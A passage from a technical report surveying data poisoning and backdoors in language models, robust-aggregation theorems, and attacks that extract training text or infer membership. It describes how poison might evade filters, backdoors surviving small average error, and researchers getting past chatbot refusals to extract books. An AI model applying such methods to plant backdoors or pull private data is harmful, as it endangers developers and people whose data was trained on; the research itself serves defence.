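Getting a token into a model's 20 most likely predictions is a much weaker effect than making the model run a command. The poison also looked like a jumble of words, and a standard quality filter caught all of it. The attacker must know how the target model splits text into tokens and train a substitute model to prepare the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues, who include El-Mhamdi, intended the method mainly to help dataset owners prove that someone trained on their data. But if an attacker could make such poison fluent, searching the corpus for a known trigger or malicious reply would not find it.

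### Models larger than any tested

No experiment described here used a model the size of today's leading ones. The largest model poisoned from the start of training had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's final mix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cautions that the 250-document result concerns gibberish output from models far smaller than the leading ones. It also does not assume that success rates from separate experiments still hold when the steps they tested are combined into one attack. The same caution applies to the estimate of 6,300 comments, which combines a survival rate for short comments with a threshold for much longer documents.

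If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, poison would make up about 3 in every 100 million tokens. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, but it also trains on much more clean data, which can weaken what it learned from the poison. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now follow pretraining with a stage that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

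## Mathematical limits on learning from partly poisoned data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue from mathematics because a theorem can cover every training method and model size at once, while experiments can test only the models and attacks that researchers choose. Their fourth premise is that secure training is at least as hard as secure mean estimation, and their fifth is that the error of secure mean estimation grows with the dimension and with the differences between honest users. For poisoning, both premises are partly right, but the theorems are less alarming about average accuracy than their survey suggests and have little to do with backdoors.

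### From averages to models

The fourth premise relies on averaging being a special case of training, with squared distance as the loss. This rules out a training method that is robust for every loss function, but it does not show that a language model, whose loss is not a squared distance, is among the hard cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore also cite earlier work, some of it their own, proving that robust averaging and robust learning from differing users are equivalent problems. The equivalence also means that, as Bareilles and colleagues note, a server that replaces the plain average with a robust one can train a model that suits the honest users, with a shortfall that depends on how robust the averaging is.

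Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error of such training into a part that shrinks with more training and a part that never goes away. They measure error by the length of the honest users' average gradient at the end of training, which would be zero at a perfect solution. In the worst case the lasting part is at least proportional to

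√(ρδ) · ζ,

where δ is the share of attackers, ζ is the typical distance between one honest user's gradient and the honest average, and ρ describes how robust the averaging rule is. Their result includes non-convex problems, whose loss can have many separate valleys, as it does for neural networks. They also designed training methods that nearly reach this floor.

### Why no method can tell who is honest

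The survey's theorem on robust averaging has a short proof. Each of N users submits a vector no longer than Δ. Attackers control f of the users, where f is less than N/2, and the developer does not know which ones. The developer tries to estimate the average of the other N − f users' vectors.

Suppose all the vectors lie along one line, with N − f users at −Δ and f users at +Δ.

1. The f users at +Δ may be the attackers. The honest average is then −Δ.
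2. Those f users may instead be honest, with the attackers hiding among the users at −Δ. The honest group then has N − 2f members at −Δ and f at +Δ, so its average is −Δ + 2fΔ/(N − f).
3. The submitted vectors are the same in both cases, so any method must treat both cases alike.
4. The two possible averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. Whatever the estimate, it is at least half that distance from one of them.

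Some case therefore has an error of at least

f/(N − f) · Δ.

More computing power does not help, because the submitted vectors contain nothing that would distinguish the two cases.

With 1,000 users, one attacker and Δ = 1, the honest users' average is either −1 or about −0.998. The best estimate lies halfway between them and is wrong by 1/999, or about 0.1% of Δ.

Plain averaging does nearly as well here. It gives −0.998, which is wrong by 0.002 if the user at +1 is the attacker. More generally, if the developer rejects every vector longer than Δ, f attackers can shift the plain average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the theorem's minimum. The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but under its assumptions, simple averaging comes close to the best possible result.

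The error looks larger when measured against the spread of honest vectors instead of their maximum length. Suppose one of 1,000 users is an attacker, and 999 users submit 0 while one submits 1. A rule that gets the right answer whenever all honest users agree must return 0, because the 1 may have come from the attacker. If the attacker instead submitted one of the 0s, the true average of the honest values is 1/999. The error is then 0.1% of the distance between the two submitted values, but 3.2% of the honest users' standard deviation, which is only 0.032. According to Bareilles and colleagues, when f of N users are attackers, the worst-case squared error of any averaging method is at least f/(N − 2f) times the variance of the honest vectors.

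### One attacker in a thousand and a trillion parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model of d = 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They assume that Δ is about √d, or one million. The error is then at least about 1,000, so the squared error, which is the figure they report, is at least about one million.

This is still 0.1% of the radius. The number is large because the vectors are long. A vector with a trillion entries of about 1 has a length of a million. If the error were spread evenly over all the entries, each would be wrong by about 0.001.

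An error of 0.1% can still matter, because honest gradients mostly cancel, so their average is much shorter than any one of them. In the earlier estimate based on measured gradient noise, the gradient from a 50-token comment was about 141 times as long as the true gradient. If an attacker wrote one comment in a thousand, and the gradients from those comments all had that length and the same direction, they would shift the average by about 14% of the true gradient's length.

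The random noise in a thousand honest comments is much larger than the attacker's push, at about 4.5 times the true gradient's length. But over a million comments, the noise would average out to about the same size as the push, because it changes direction from one batch to the next while the push does not. This rough calculation assumes that the attacker can write comments whose gradients all point the same way.

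The survey's example also combines two incompatible assumptions. A radius of √d is natural if honest users differ by about 1 in each of d directions, but in the proof, users are at opposite ends of a single direction, each a million units from the centre. Users who differ slightly in every direction are not arranged that way, and a good method can exploit that fact.

### Errors that do not grow with dimension

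The main objection to the fifth premise comes from robust statistics. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, assume that honest vectors are independent samples from one distribution, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. An attacker may inspect the samples and replace any share ε of them. With enough samples, an efficient method can still find the true mean to within a constant multiple of

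σ√ε.

This formula does not depend on the dimension. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring the constant, the error is about 0.03 whether the model has a hundred parameters or a trillion.

Simpler methods do much worse. In d dimensions, a typical honest vector is about σ√d from the mean, and these vectors point in different directions. Attackers can place their vectors at the same distance but all in one direction. None of these vectors looks odd by itself, but together they shift the plain average by about εσ√d, which is 1,000 in the survey's example. The median of each coordinate and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can both have errors of the same order.

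The better methods look for attackers who act together. If a share ε of the vectors shifts the average by an amount s in some direction, those vectors must lie about s/ε away in that direction. They then add about ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance there. For a shift of 1,000 and a share of 0.001, this is a billion, while honest users contribute at most 1. One such method, called filtering, has three steps:

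1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance there is not much more than honest users could produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or give less weight to the vectors that lie furthest out in that direction, and start again.

Filtering discards some honest vectors, but it discards more of the attackers'. Attackers can avoid the filter by choosing random directions, but then their vectors mostly cancel out and do little harm.

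The table compares the survey's minimum error when one of 1,000 users is an attacker and Δ = √d to the result for σ = 1. The last two columns omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Parameters | Survey's minimum error | Error with bounded spread | Samples needed for the bounded-spread result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% of 10 = 0.01 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% of 1,000 = 1 | 0.03 | 1 billion |
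| 1 trillion | 0.1% of 1 million = 1,000 | 0.03 | 10¹⁵ |

The two results are consistent. In the survey's worst case for a trillion parameters, one honest user in 999 is two million units from the rest, so the standard deviation among honest users in that direction is about 63,000. Multiplying this by √0.001 gives 2,000, the same order of magnitude as the survey's 1,000. However high the dimension, a large error is unavoidable only if honest users differ enormously in at least one direction.

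Diakonikolas and Kane also describe limits that more data cannot remove. If honest vectors are known only to have a spread of at most σ, no method of estimating their average can improve on an error of σ√ε by more than a constant factor. Two honest populations may differ only in a rare group that makes up a fraction ε of the population and is extreme enough to affect the average. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data can imitate or erase that group, so nobody can tell which population is the real one.

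### Too few samples and uneven spread

The bounded-spread result requires about d/ε samples. For a trillion parameters and one attacker in a thousand, that is 10¹⁵ samples. Olmo 3's final mix would be too small even if every token counted as an independent sample, because 10¹⁵ is about 170 times the number of tokens it contains.

A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 8 trillion samples, all of them gradients at the same parameter values. Some developers train models of that size on more than 8 trillion tokens, but training changes the parameters after every small batch. By the same formula, a batch of a million independent samples would be enough for only about 1,000 parameters.

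When samples are this scarce, attackers may not be the main source of error. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the plain average of n honest d-dimensional vectors with a spread of 1 in every direction is typically √(d/n) from the true mean. With 1,000 users and a trillion parameters, that distance is about 32,000. The survey's theorem avoids this problem because it is only about estimating the average of the honest users who took part, not of the population they came from.

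The other difficulty is that σ is the largest spread in any direction. If honest users' data has a spread of 1 in most directions but 100 on one divisive question, σ is 100 and the error can be about 3 instead of 0.03. Gradients from text probably have this uneven spread, since a few words are very common and most are rare.

Even a small error in the average can be large for a minority. In the earlier example of a home-repair forum, 15 of 995 honest users wrote in a rare dialect, and an attacker imitated them with five accounts. Suppose one direction is 1 for users who write in the dialect and 0 for everyone else. The honest average is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.12. With ε = 0.005, σ√ε is about 0.009. An error of that size is tiny for the forum as a whole, but it is more than half of what the honest dialect speakers contribute to the average. A method could therefore meet the guarantee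 and still lose much of the information that distinguishes those users.

### Turning false gradients into false data

Most of these theorems concern Byzantine participants, who can submit any vector as a gradient, whereas someone who posts on a forum can only supply text. Since any text produces some gradient, a defence that stops Byzantine participants also stops poisoners. But an impossibility result about Byzantine participants applies to poisoners only if data can do as much harm as arbitrary gradients.

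Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that it can in one setting. In personalised learning, each user n has a model θₙ, and a shared model ρ connects them. A phone keyboard might work like this, adapting to its owner while borrowing from what other people type. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

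where Lₙ is user n's loss and λ sets how strongly the personal models and the shared model pull on each other. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, meaning that they have no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. It also assumes that anyone who supplies enough data will get the personal model they prefer.

Suppose a malicious device could bring the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down to a fixed vector g. The attacker can get the same result with data, in two steps:

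1. The attacker works out which personal model would pull on the shared model in exactly the same way. Since the pull at the target is 2λ(target − θ), the answer is θ = target − g/(2λ).
2. The attacker makes up many questions and answers them as that model would. With enough of these examples, training gives the attacker this personal model, which then pulls the shared model to the target.

The number of examples an attacker needs depends on how unusual they are allowed to look. In linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, one example is enough. But its inputs must grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its answer in proportion to N², so a simple check could catch it. With inputs of ordinary size, the attacker needs on the order of N² examples.

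Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried the attack on pictures of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 pictures each, and the attacker needed about 2,000 poisoned pictures to make the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Replacing the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance limits each user's pull on the shared model to λ, however far away their personal model is. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when this change was made.

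Because of the equivalence, the impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. In this setting, no method can guarantee an error smaller than f/(N − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. The survey's theorem has the same ratio, so with one attacker in a thousand users, the ratio is again about 0.1%.

### How far the equivalence extends

The equivalence's assumptions, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention, exclude chatbots because a chatbot usually has one set of parameters for everybody and its loss is not convex. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that deep neural networks have no unique preferred model, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network does. Their theory covers at most the last layer of such a network, with the other layers fixed, and only if the attacker can construct an input with any internal representation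 they choose.

Outside those assumptions, Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments with secret prompts suggest that text can push a language model's parameters in a chosen direction. But nobody has shown that text can produce every gradient a Byzantine participant could send.

Data poisoners are provably weaker than Byzantine participants in at least one respect. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a robustly trained model works on new data by measuring stability, which is how much the model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable method may fit its training data well but fail on unseen data. For convex losses and a leading robust averaging rule, f poisoners among n participants add instability proportional to f/(n − f). If f Byzantine participants make up a third or more of all participants,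 they add instability at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)).

With 490 attackers among 1,000 participants, the expression for data poisoning is about 0.96 and the Byzantine one is about 4.9. Both leave out constants, so their ratio is not exact. However, only the Byzantine expression grows without limit as attackers approach half of all participants. In the proof, Byzantine participants watch what honest ones send and change their behaviour when a single honest example changes. Data poisoners cannot do this because they must choose their data before training begins.

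This does not contradict the 2022 equivalence, which concerns where the shared model ends up when the false gradients converge. Boudou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which both kinds of attacker did similar damage to a model's fit to its training data. They have no matching lower bound for Byzantine groups smaller than a third, so the gap is unproved for the much smaller shares of poison that are plausible on the web.

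### When plain averaging does better

Attackers who can change only the labels of examples are weaker still. Against them, rules designed for robustness do not always do better than plain averaging. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if honest participants' data differ enough, averaging has the lowest possible error under such attacks, up to a constant factor.

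Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found the same in networks without a central server. In one experiment, each of ten participants had pictures of only one handwritten digit, and one participant replaced each label b with 9 − b. A weighted average performed well in both networks tested. Five robust rules did worse than the weighted average in one of the networks, where the participants' connections were less favourable.

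This happened because each honest participant looked like an outlier. The participant with all the 7s produces gradients unlike anyone else's, so a rule that gives less weight to unusual gradients may also give less weight to what the model needs to learn about 7s. False labels can only change a gradient by a limited amount. When participants' data differ enough, a poisoned gradient is not much further from the average than an honest one, and including it does less harm than excluding honest participants.

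Peng and colleagues stress that label poisoning is far from the worst case. A forum commenter has more freedom than a label poisoner, because the commenter chooses both the context and the words that follow. Raters who compare two model-written answers are closer to label poisoners, since they supply only a preference. Discarding unusual votes from these raters may do more harm than good, though neither paper tested this.

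### Model size and two common defences

Hoang's result about linear and logistic regression shows why some robust rules fail in high dimensions. An attacker can make training stop at any model they choose once there are about 169·(H/P)² parameters, where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. The result covers both clipping, which shortens every gradient above a certain length, and the geometric median.

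For the geometric median, one can imagine each gradient pulling the estimate towards itself with a force of exactly 1, however long the gradient is. Honest gradients in D dimensions point in nearly random directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. Hoang proved that their expected total is at most about 12H/√D. The attacker then chooses examples that the target model already answers perfectly. At the target model, these examples have a gradient of zero, so they hold the median at zero unless the honest gradients pull harder than P. It stays there if

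12H/√D ≤ P, or D ≥ 144·(H/P)².

Allowing for random variation raises the figure from 144 to 169. With 100 honest examples per poisoned one and 1.7 million parameters, the pull from the honest examples is only about 0.009H, less than the 0.01H that the attacker can supply. The median gradient is then zero and training stops, even though nearly every example contradicts the model. In linear regression, the attacker can draw inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones, so the inputs alone do not show which examples are poisoned.

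The theorem proves that training would stay at the attacker's model if it arrived there, but not that it would arrive there. Its main form also requires at least 6,272·D·ln D honest examples, where D is the number of parameters. For 1.7 million parameters, that is about 150 billion examples. For larger models with fewer examples per parameter, Hoang gives another condition, in which the poison needed grows with the square root of the honest data, so a hundred times as much honest data requires about ten times as much poison. This is slower growth than if the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, but faster than in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, where the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant.

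The theorem also covers only clipping and the geometric median, although Hoang suspects that the problem is more general. With 150 billion examples and 1.7 million parameters, a filter of the kind Diakonikolas and Kane describe would have plenty of samples. It should be able to detect the average of the honest gradients, which is still clear at the attacker's target. Hoang's result is therefore good evidence against relying on either defence in large models, but not against every possible defence.

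### How damage grows with the poison rate

The theorems so far set limits on the worst case. A developer may also want to know how much a model would improve if its training data contained a tenth as much poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this experimentally and mathematically in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*.

Researchers trained language models on data with different poison rates ε and compared each with a model of the same design trained on clean data for the same time. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law, C·εᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a that changed during training and tended to be higher for larger models.

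A simple smooth model predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with a loss of θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poisoned data. Training minimises

(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The damage on clean data is therefore ε². Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for smooth models in general. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. A tenth as much poison then does about a hundredth of the damage.

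Heavy-tailed data can change this. If rare honest examples are extreme and important, a developer who caps extreme values at a threshold τ loses some of their information. Raising τ preserves more of that information but gives poison more influence. The best threshold balances these two effects and depends on the poison rate, so the error can scale as a fractional power of that rate.

Halder and colleagues worked this out for a simplified form of linear regression in which each example involves only one of many coordinates. The probability that an honest value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. There are two cases for q = 3.

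With few examples per coordinate, the damage is roughly τ⁻³ + ετ². The two terms are equal when τ = ε^(−1/5), which gives damage proportional to ε^(3/5). With very many examples per coordinate, the damage is roughly (τ⁻² + ετ)². The terms inside the brackets are equal when τ = ε^(−1/3), which gives damage proportional to ε^(4/3). For other values of q, the exponents of ε are q/(q + 2) and 2 − 2/q, respectively.

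The table shows how much of the damage at a 1% poison rate would remain at lower rates.

| Poison rate | Smooth model (exponent 2) | Heavy tails, many examples per coordinate (4/3) | Heavy tails, few examples per coordinate (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

Cleaning the data helps least when examples are scarce. When each coordinate has many examples, every coordinate gets a little poison, and honest data dilute it. When each has only a few, most coordinates get no poison, but one that gets even a single poisoned example may have almost no honest data to dilute it. Lowering the poison rate then reduces the number of damaged coordinates, but not the damage to each. The Brightwell filter is like a coordinate with little honest data, because hardly anyone else writes about it.

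These exact results apply only to the simplified model, and they assume the developer picks the best threshold for the poison rate, which would be unknown in practice. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as a similar threshold in language models, because the models learn some directions much more slowly than others. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a model with about 168 million parameters, but they describe the link as a hypothesis. Their experiments also used more poison than most studies of targeted attacks, and they say that very low poison rates need further work.

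### Backdoors and narrow contexts

All these results measure error over the whole model or all of its ordinary data, but a backdoor can work even when both kinds of error are small. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If C were 1, even the pessimistic exponent of 0.6 would predict a rise in perplexity of only about 0.03%, and the smooth model would predict practically none. The trigger still made the language model produce gibberish. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned also did as well as a clean model on ordinary benchmarks.

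A proof that poison barely changes average accuracy would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The survey's theorem also doesn't prove that backdoors are unavoidable, since an error of 0.1% in an average gradient may have no noticeable effect on the model's behavior. The theorems don't establish how much a small change in the parameters can alter the response to one rare prompt, which is what matters most for a targeted attack.

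The survey's ratio is more worrying for narrow groups. Five attackers among the home-repair forum's 1,000 users give f/(N − f) = 5/995, or 0.5%. Among the 20 accounts that write in the dialect, which a model may treat as a separate context, the ratio is 5/15, or 33%. No method that relies only on what people submitted can offer a useful guarantee when attackers make up at least half of the people who discuss a subject, as they easily could with an obscure water filter.

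El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect such majorities to become more common as generative AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run. They also note that the average of honest users' data is not always a good target, because real people spread hatred and misinformation too. A perfectly robust method would reproduce those users' views.

The two cases in the proof look identical only because the developer sees nothing but the submitted vectors. The developer could tell them apart with other evidence, such as confirmation that an account belongs to a real plumber or a test of whether the Brightwell filter removes lead.

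## What attackers can recover about the training data

Unlike poisoners, who have to act before training ends, privacy attackers can query the finished model. The most ambitious try to extract text from the training data. Others only want to confirm that the developer used a particular document or a particular person's writing. Success at this second kind of attack ranges from little better than guessing, for a typical web page, to nearly perfect, for some people whose writing went into a small fine-tuning dataset.

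### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test uses passages of 100 tokens from a model's known training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and compare its continuation with the other 50 (the suffix). In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it produces only one continuation, which must match the suffix exactly.

This version can miss text that the model has clearly stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave LLaMA 1 13B, an open model from Meta, the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The continuation it produced by always picking the most probable token differed slightly from the book, so the simple test would record a failure. But chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, and the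 exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%. To calculate this, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉).

If a model produces the exact suffix with probability p on each try, someone who tries n times gets it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the *Gatsby* passage, that probability is 79% with 10 tries and 99% with 32. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, an attacker would need about 2,300 tries for a 90% chance of success.

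The measured rate also depends on how close the match must be. Two other likely continuations of the *Gatsby* passage differed from the book by only a few tokens, and counting them raises the probability from 14.3% to at least 35.8%. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word and 2.57% with small differences. Near matches matter more for copyright than for privacy, because a novel is still recognisable with a few words changed, but an address with the wrong house number is a different address.

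A chatbot can produce an exact match without having memorized the text, either because the user has just typed it in or because it is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. Memorization can explain only the difference between the two success rates.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

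In 2021, Carlini and other researchers extracted word-for-word training text from GPT-2 by generating many samples and using a membership test to find the copied ones. Nasr and colleagues also extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. The longest exact passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters, or about 700 words.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained much longer passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got round their safeguards.

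Software measured the results by finding runs of words that appeared in the same order in both the output and the book. It joined runs separated by only a few words and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
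| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

Each row describes a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorized more than this method could recover. The queries that produced these continuations cost about $120 for Claude and less than $10 for each of the other models.

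As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening even approximately, so the long passages from older books are very unlikely to have been lucky guesses.

Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less, although the researchers had mainly picked books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily. Attempts to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, failed on all four models, even though developers have often trained models on a book collection that includes it.

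### A famous novel and a private address

The book experiment shows that commercial models can store very long texts word for word, and that training a model to refuse does not remove those texts. It is weak evidence about whether models store a post that appeared only once. The web contains many copies of a famous novel, as well as quotations from it in reviews, essays and fan pages, whereas Anna Weber's address may appear in just one comment.

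Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested a case closer to Weber's, using 500 documents from the training data of Pythia, the open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Three hundred contained a real email address and 200 a telephone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number and let it try 32 times to produce what came next. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact address or number and did not also produce it after text from an unrelated document. The second condition excludes common strings that the model might produce anywhere.

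By this measure, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for telephone numbers. It was 35.8% in code and similar files and 12.1% in ordinary prose. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters leaked 5.6% of the same documents.

Maricato chose these documents because they contained contact details, so 16.6% is not the leak rate for training documents in general. Some of the details probably appeared more than once. A programmer's email address, for instance, may be at the top of hundreds of files. Maricato found no measurable reduction in the leak rate for models trained on deduplicated data, but removing duplicate documents usually doesn't remove a line that many different files share. The results therefore don't show the leak rate for an address that appears only once.

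The attacker also needs to know the text just before the address, and anyone who has that text may already have the whole page. The attack is most harmful when the page has since disappeared, or when the developer trained on emails or other data that was never public.

### Comparing a model with reference models

Membership inference doesn't require the model to reproduce its training text, as extraction does, but checking for an unusually low loss is an unreliable way to tell whether the model was trained on a comment. A comment made up of stock phrases has a low loss in any model, and an odd one may have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

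The strongest attacks correct for this with reference models, which the attacker trains to see how the document's loss changes when it is in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method with three steps:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. About half of them will then have trained on any given document.
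2. Measure the document's loss in every reference model. This gives one range of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
3. Measure its loss in the target model and calculate how much better it fits the first range than the second.

Suppose the Brightwell comment has an average loss of 3.0 in models that trained on it and 3.2 in models that did not, and that the losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the comment's loss in the target model is 2.9, that value is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that trained on the comment as for one that did not. This is weak evidence that the target model trained on it.

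Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on web text, some on more than 20 billion tokens. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and each attack usually used 128 reference models. They report success as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

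When models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, the attack's AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model. Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Larger models were also easier to attack when all sizes trained on the same amount of text.

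An attacker can have good evidence that a model trained on a document without being able to recover any of it. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. But even for the most extractable of these, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of getting the suffix.

### Misleading tests of membership

Some researchers have reported much higher success rates, but often because the training documents in their tests were older than the non-training documents. An attack can then succeed by recognising dates or topics. Maricato showed this on a popular benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, where a program that only counted words, without using the language model, reached an AUC of 0.97.

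Yin and colleagues' attack trains the target model further to reconstruct passages. One of its best results, an AUC of 0.924 on academic papers, has a similar problem because the papers outside the training set were all more recent than the developer's collection.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports an attack on commercial models that works without access to their token probabilities. On average, it detected 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of texts that were not used for training. Developers of such models rarely publish their training data, so these figures depend heavily on how well the researchers could establish which texts were used.

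With open models, researchers can check directly whether a text was in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models while controlling for differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. The best AUC was 0.68. Attacks worked better on models with 13 billion parameters than on those with 1 billion, but did not improve further at 32 billion.

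### One document or a whole collection

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions. The developers of OLMo 2 had published both the training data and its order, so the researchers could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, and change only the documents they chose. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. As the reference, they used the developers' own model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions.

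Their main results are for 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of pairs, training raised the inserted document's probability more than its partner's. The AUC was 0.767. But when the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of the documents left out, they detected just 3.8% of those inserted.

Suppose an attacker screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At these rates, the test would correctly flag about 8 documents and wrongly flag about 998. More than 99% of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data, even with a reference model that no real attacker would have. A reference trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good, with an AUC of 0.745. Using an earlier published version of the model as the reference gave an AUC of only 0.603, and no attack without a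 reference exceeded 0.566.

Results also varied by document type. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, are probably the closest match to comments on a home-repair forum. With a separate threshold for these posts, the test caught 52% of them at the same 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5.5% of academic papers. The posts were short and often formulaic, so their scores varied less and the small effect of training was easier to see. Post-training made them harder to detect, cutting the AUC from 0.962 to 0.745.

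Here too, repetition made detection easier. The test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough, since each is based on about 100 pairs.

Showing that a developer used a whole collection is much easier than showing that it used a single document, because the small effects of each document add up. With 13 matched pairs, a standard statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data. A forum's owner might therefore be able to prove that a developer used the forum, even if no commenter could prove that their own post was included.

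However, the comparison documents must be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Training on some academic papers also raised the probability that the model assigned to other papers, and this effect was larger than the effect of inserting a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers they had not inserted with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

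### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers often train on them several times, so each example has more influence on the model. Many developers also fine-tune openly available models, so the attacker may have the original model as a good reference for comparison.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the original at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token even in these places. The text's score is P/N, where P is the sum of all increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities and N is the sum of all decreases. A text with increases totalling 6 and decreases totalling 2 would score 3.

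For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the method detected 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false alarm rate, while the best earlier method detected 17.5%. For the much larger Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on news, the figures were 46.7% and 15.8%.

How the developer fine-tunes the model strongly affects how much of the training data an attacker can detect. When Ilić and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters on another set of news articles, the attack detected 82.6% of the training texts. When they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of additional ones, it detected 1.5%. LoRA hid the training data less well in Llama-2-7B, where the detection rate fell from 99.0% to 17.6%.

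### Whether a model learned from a particular person

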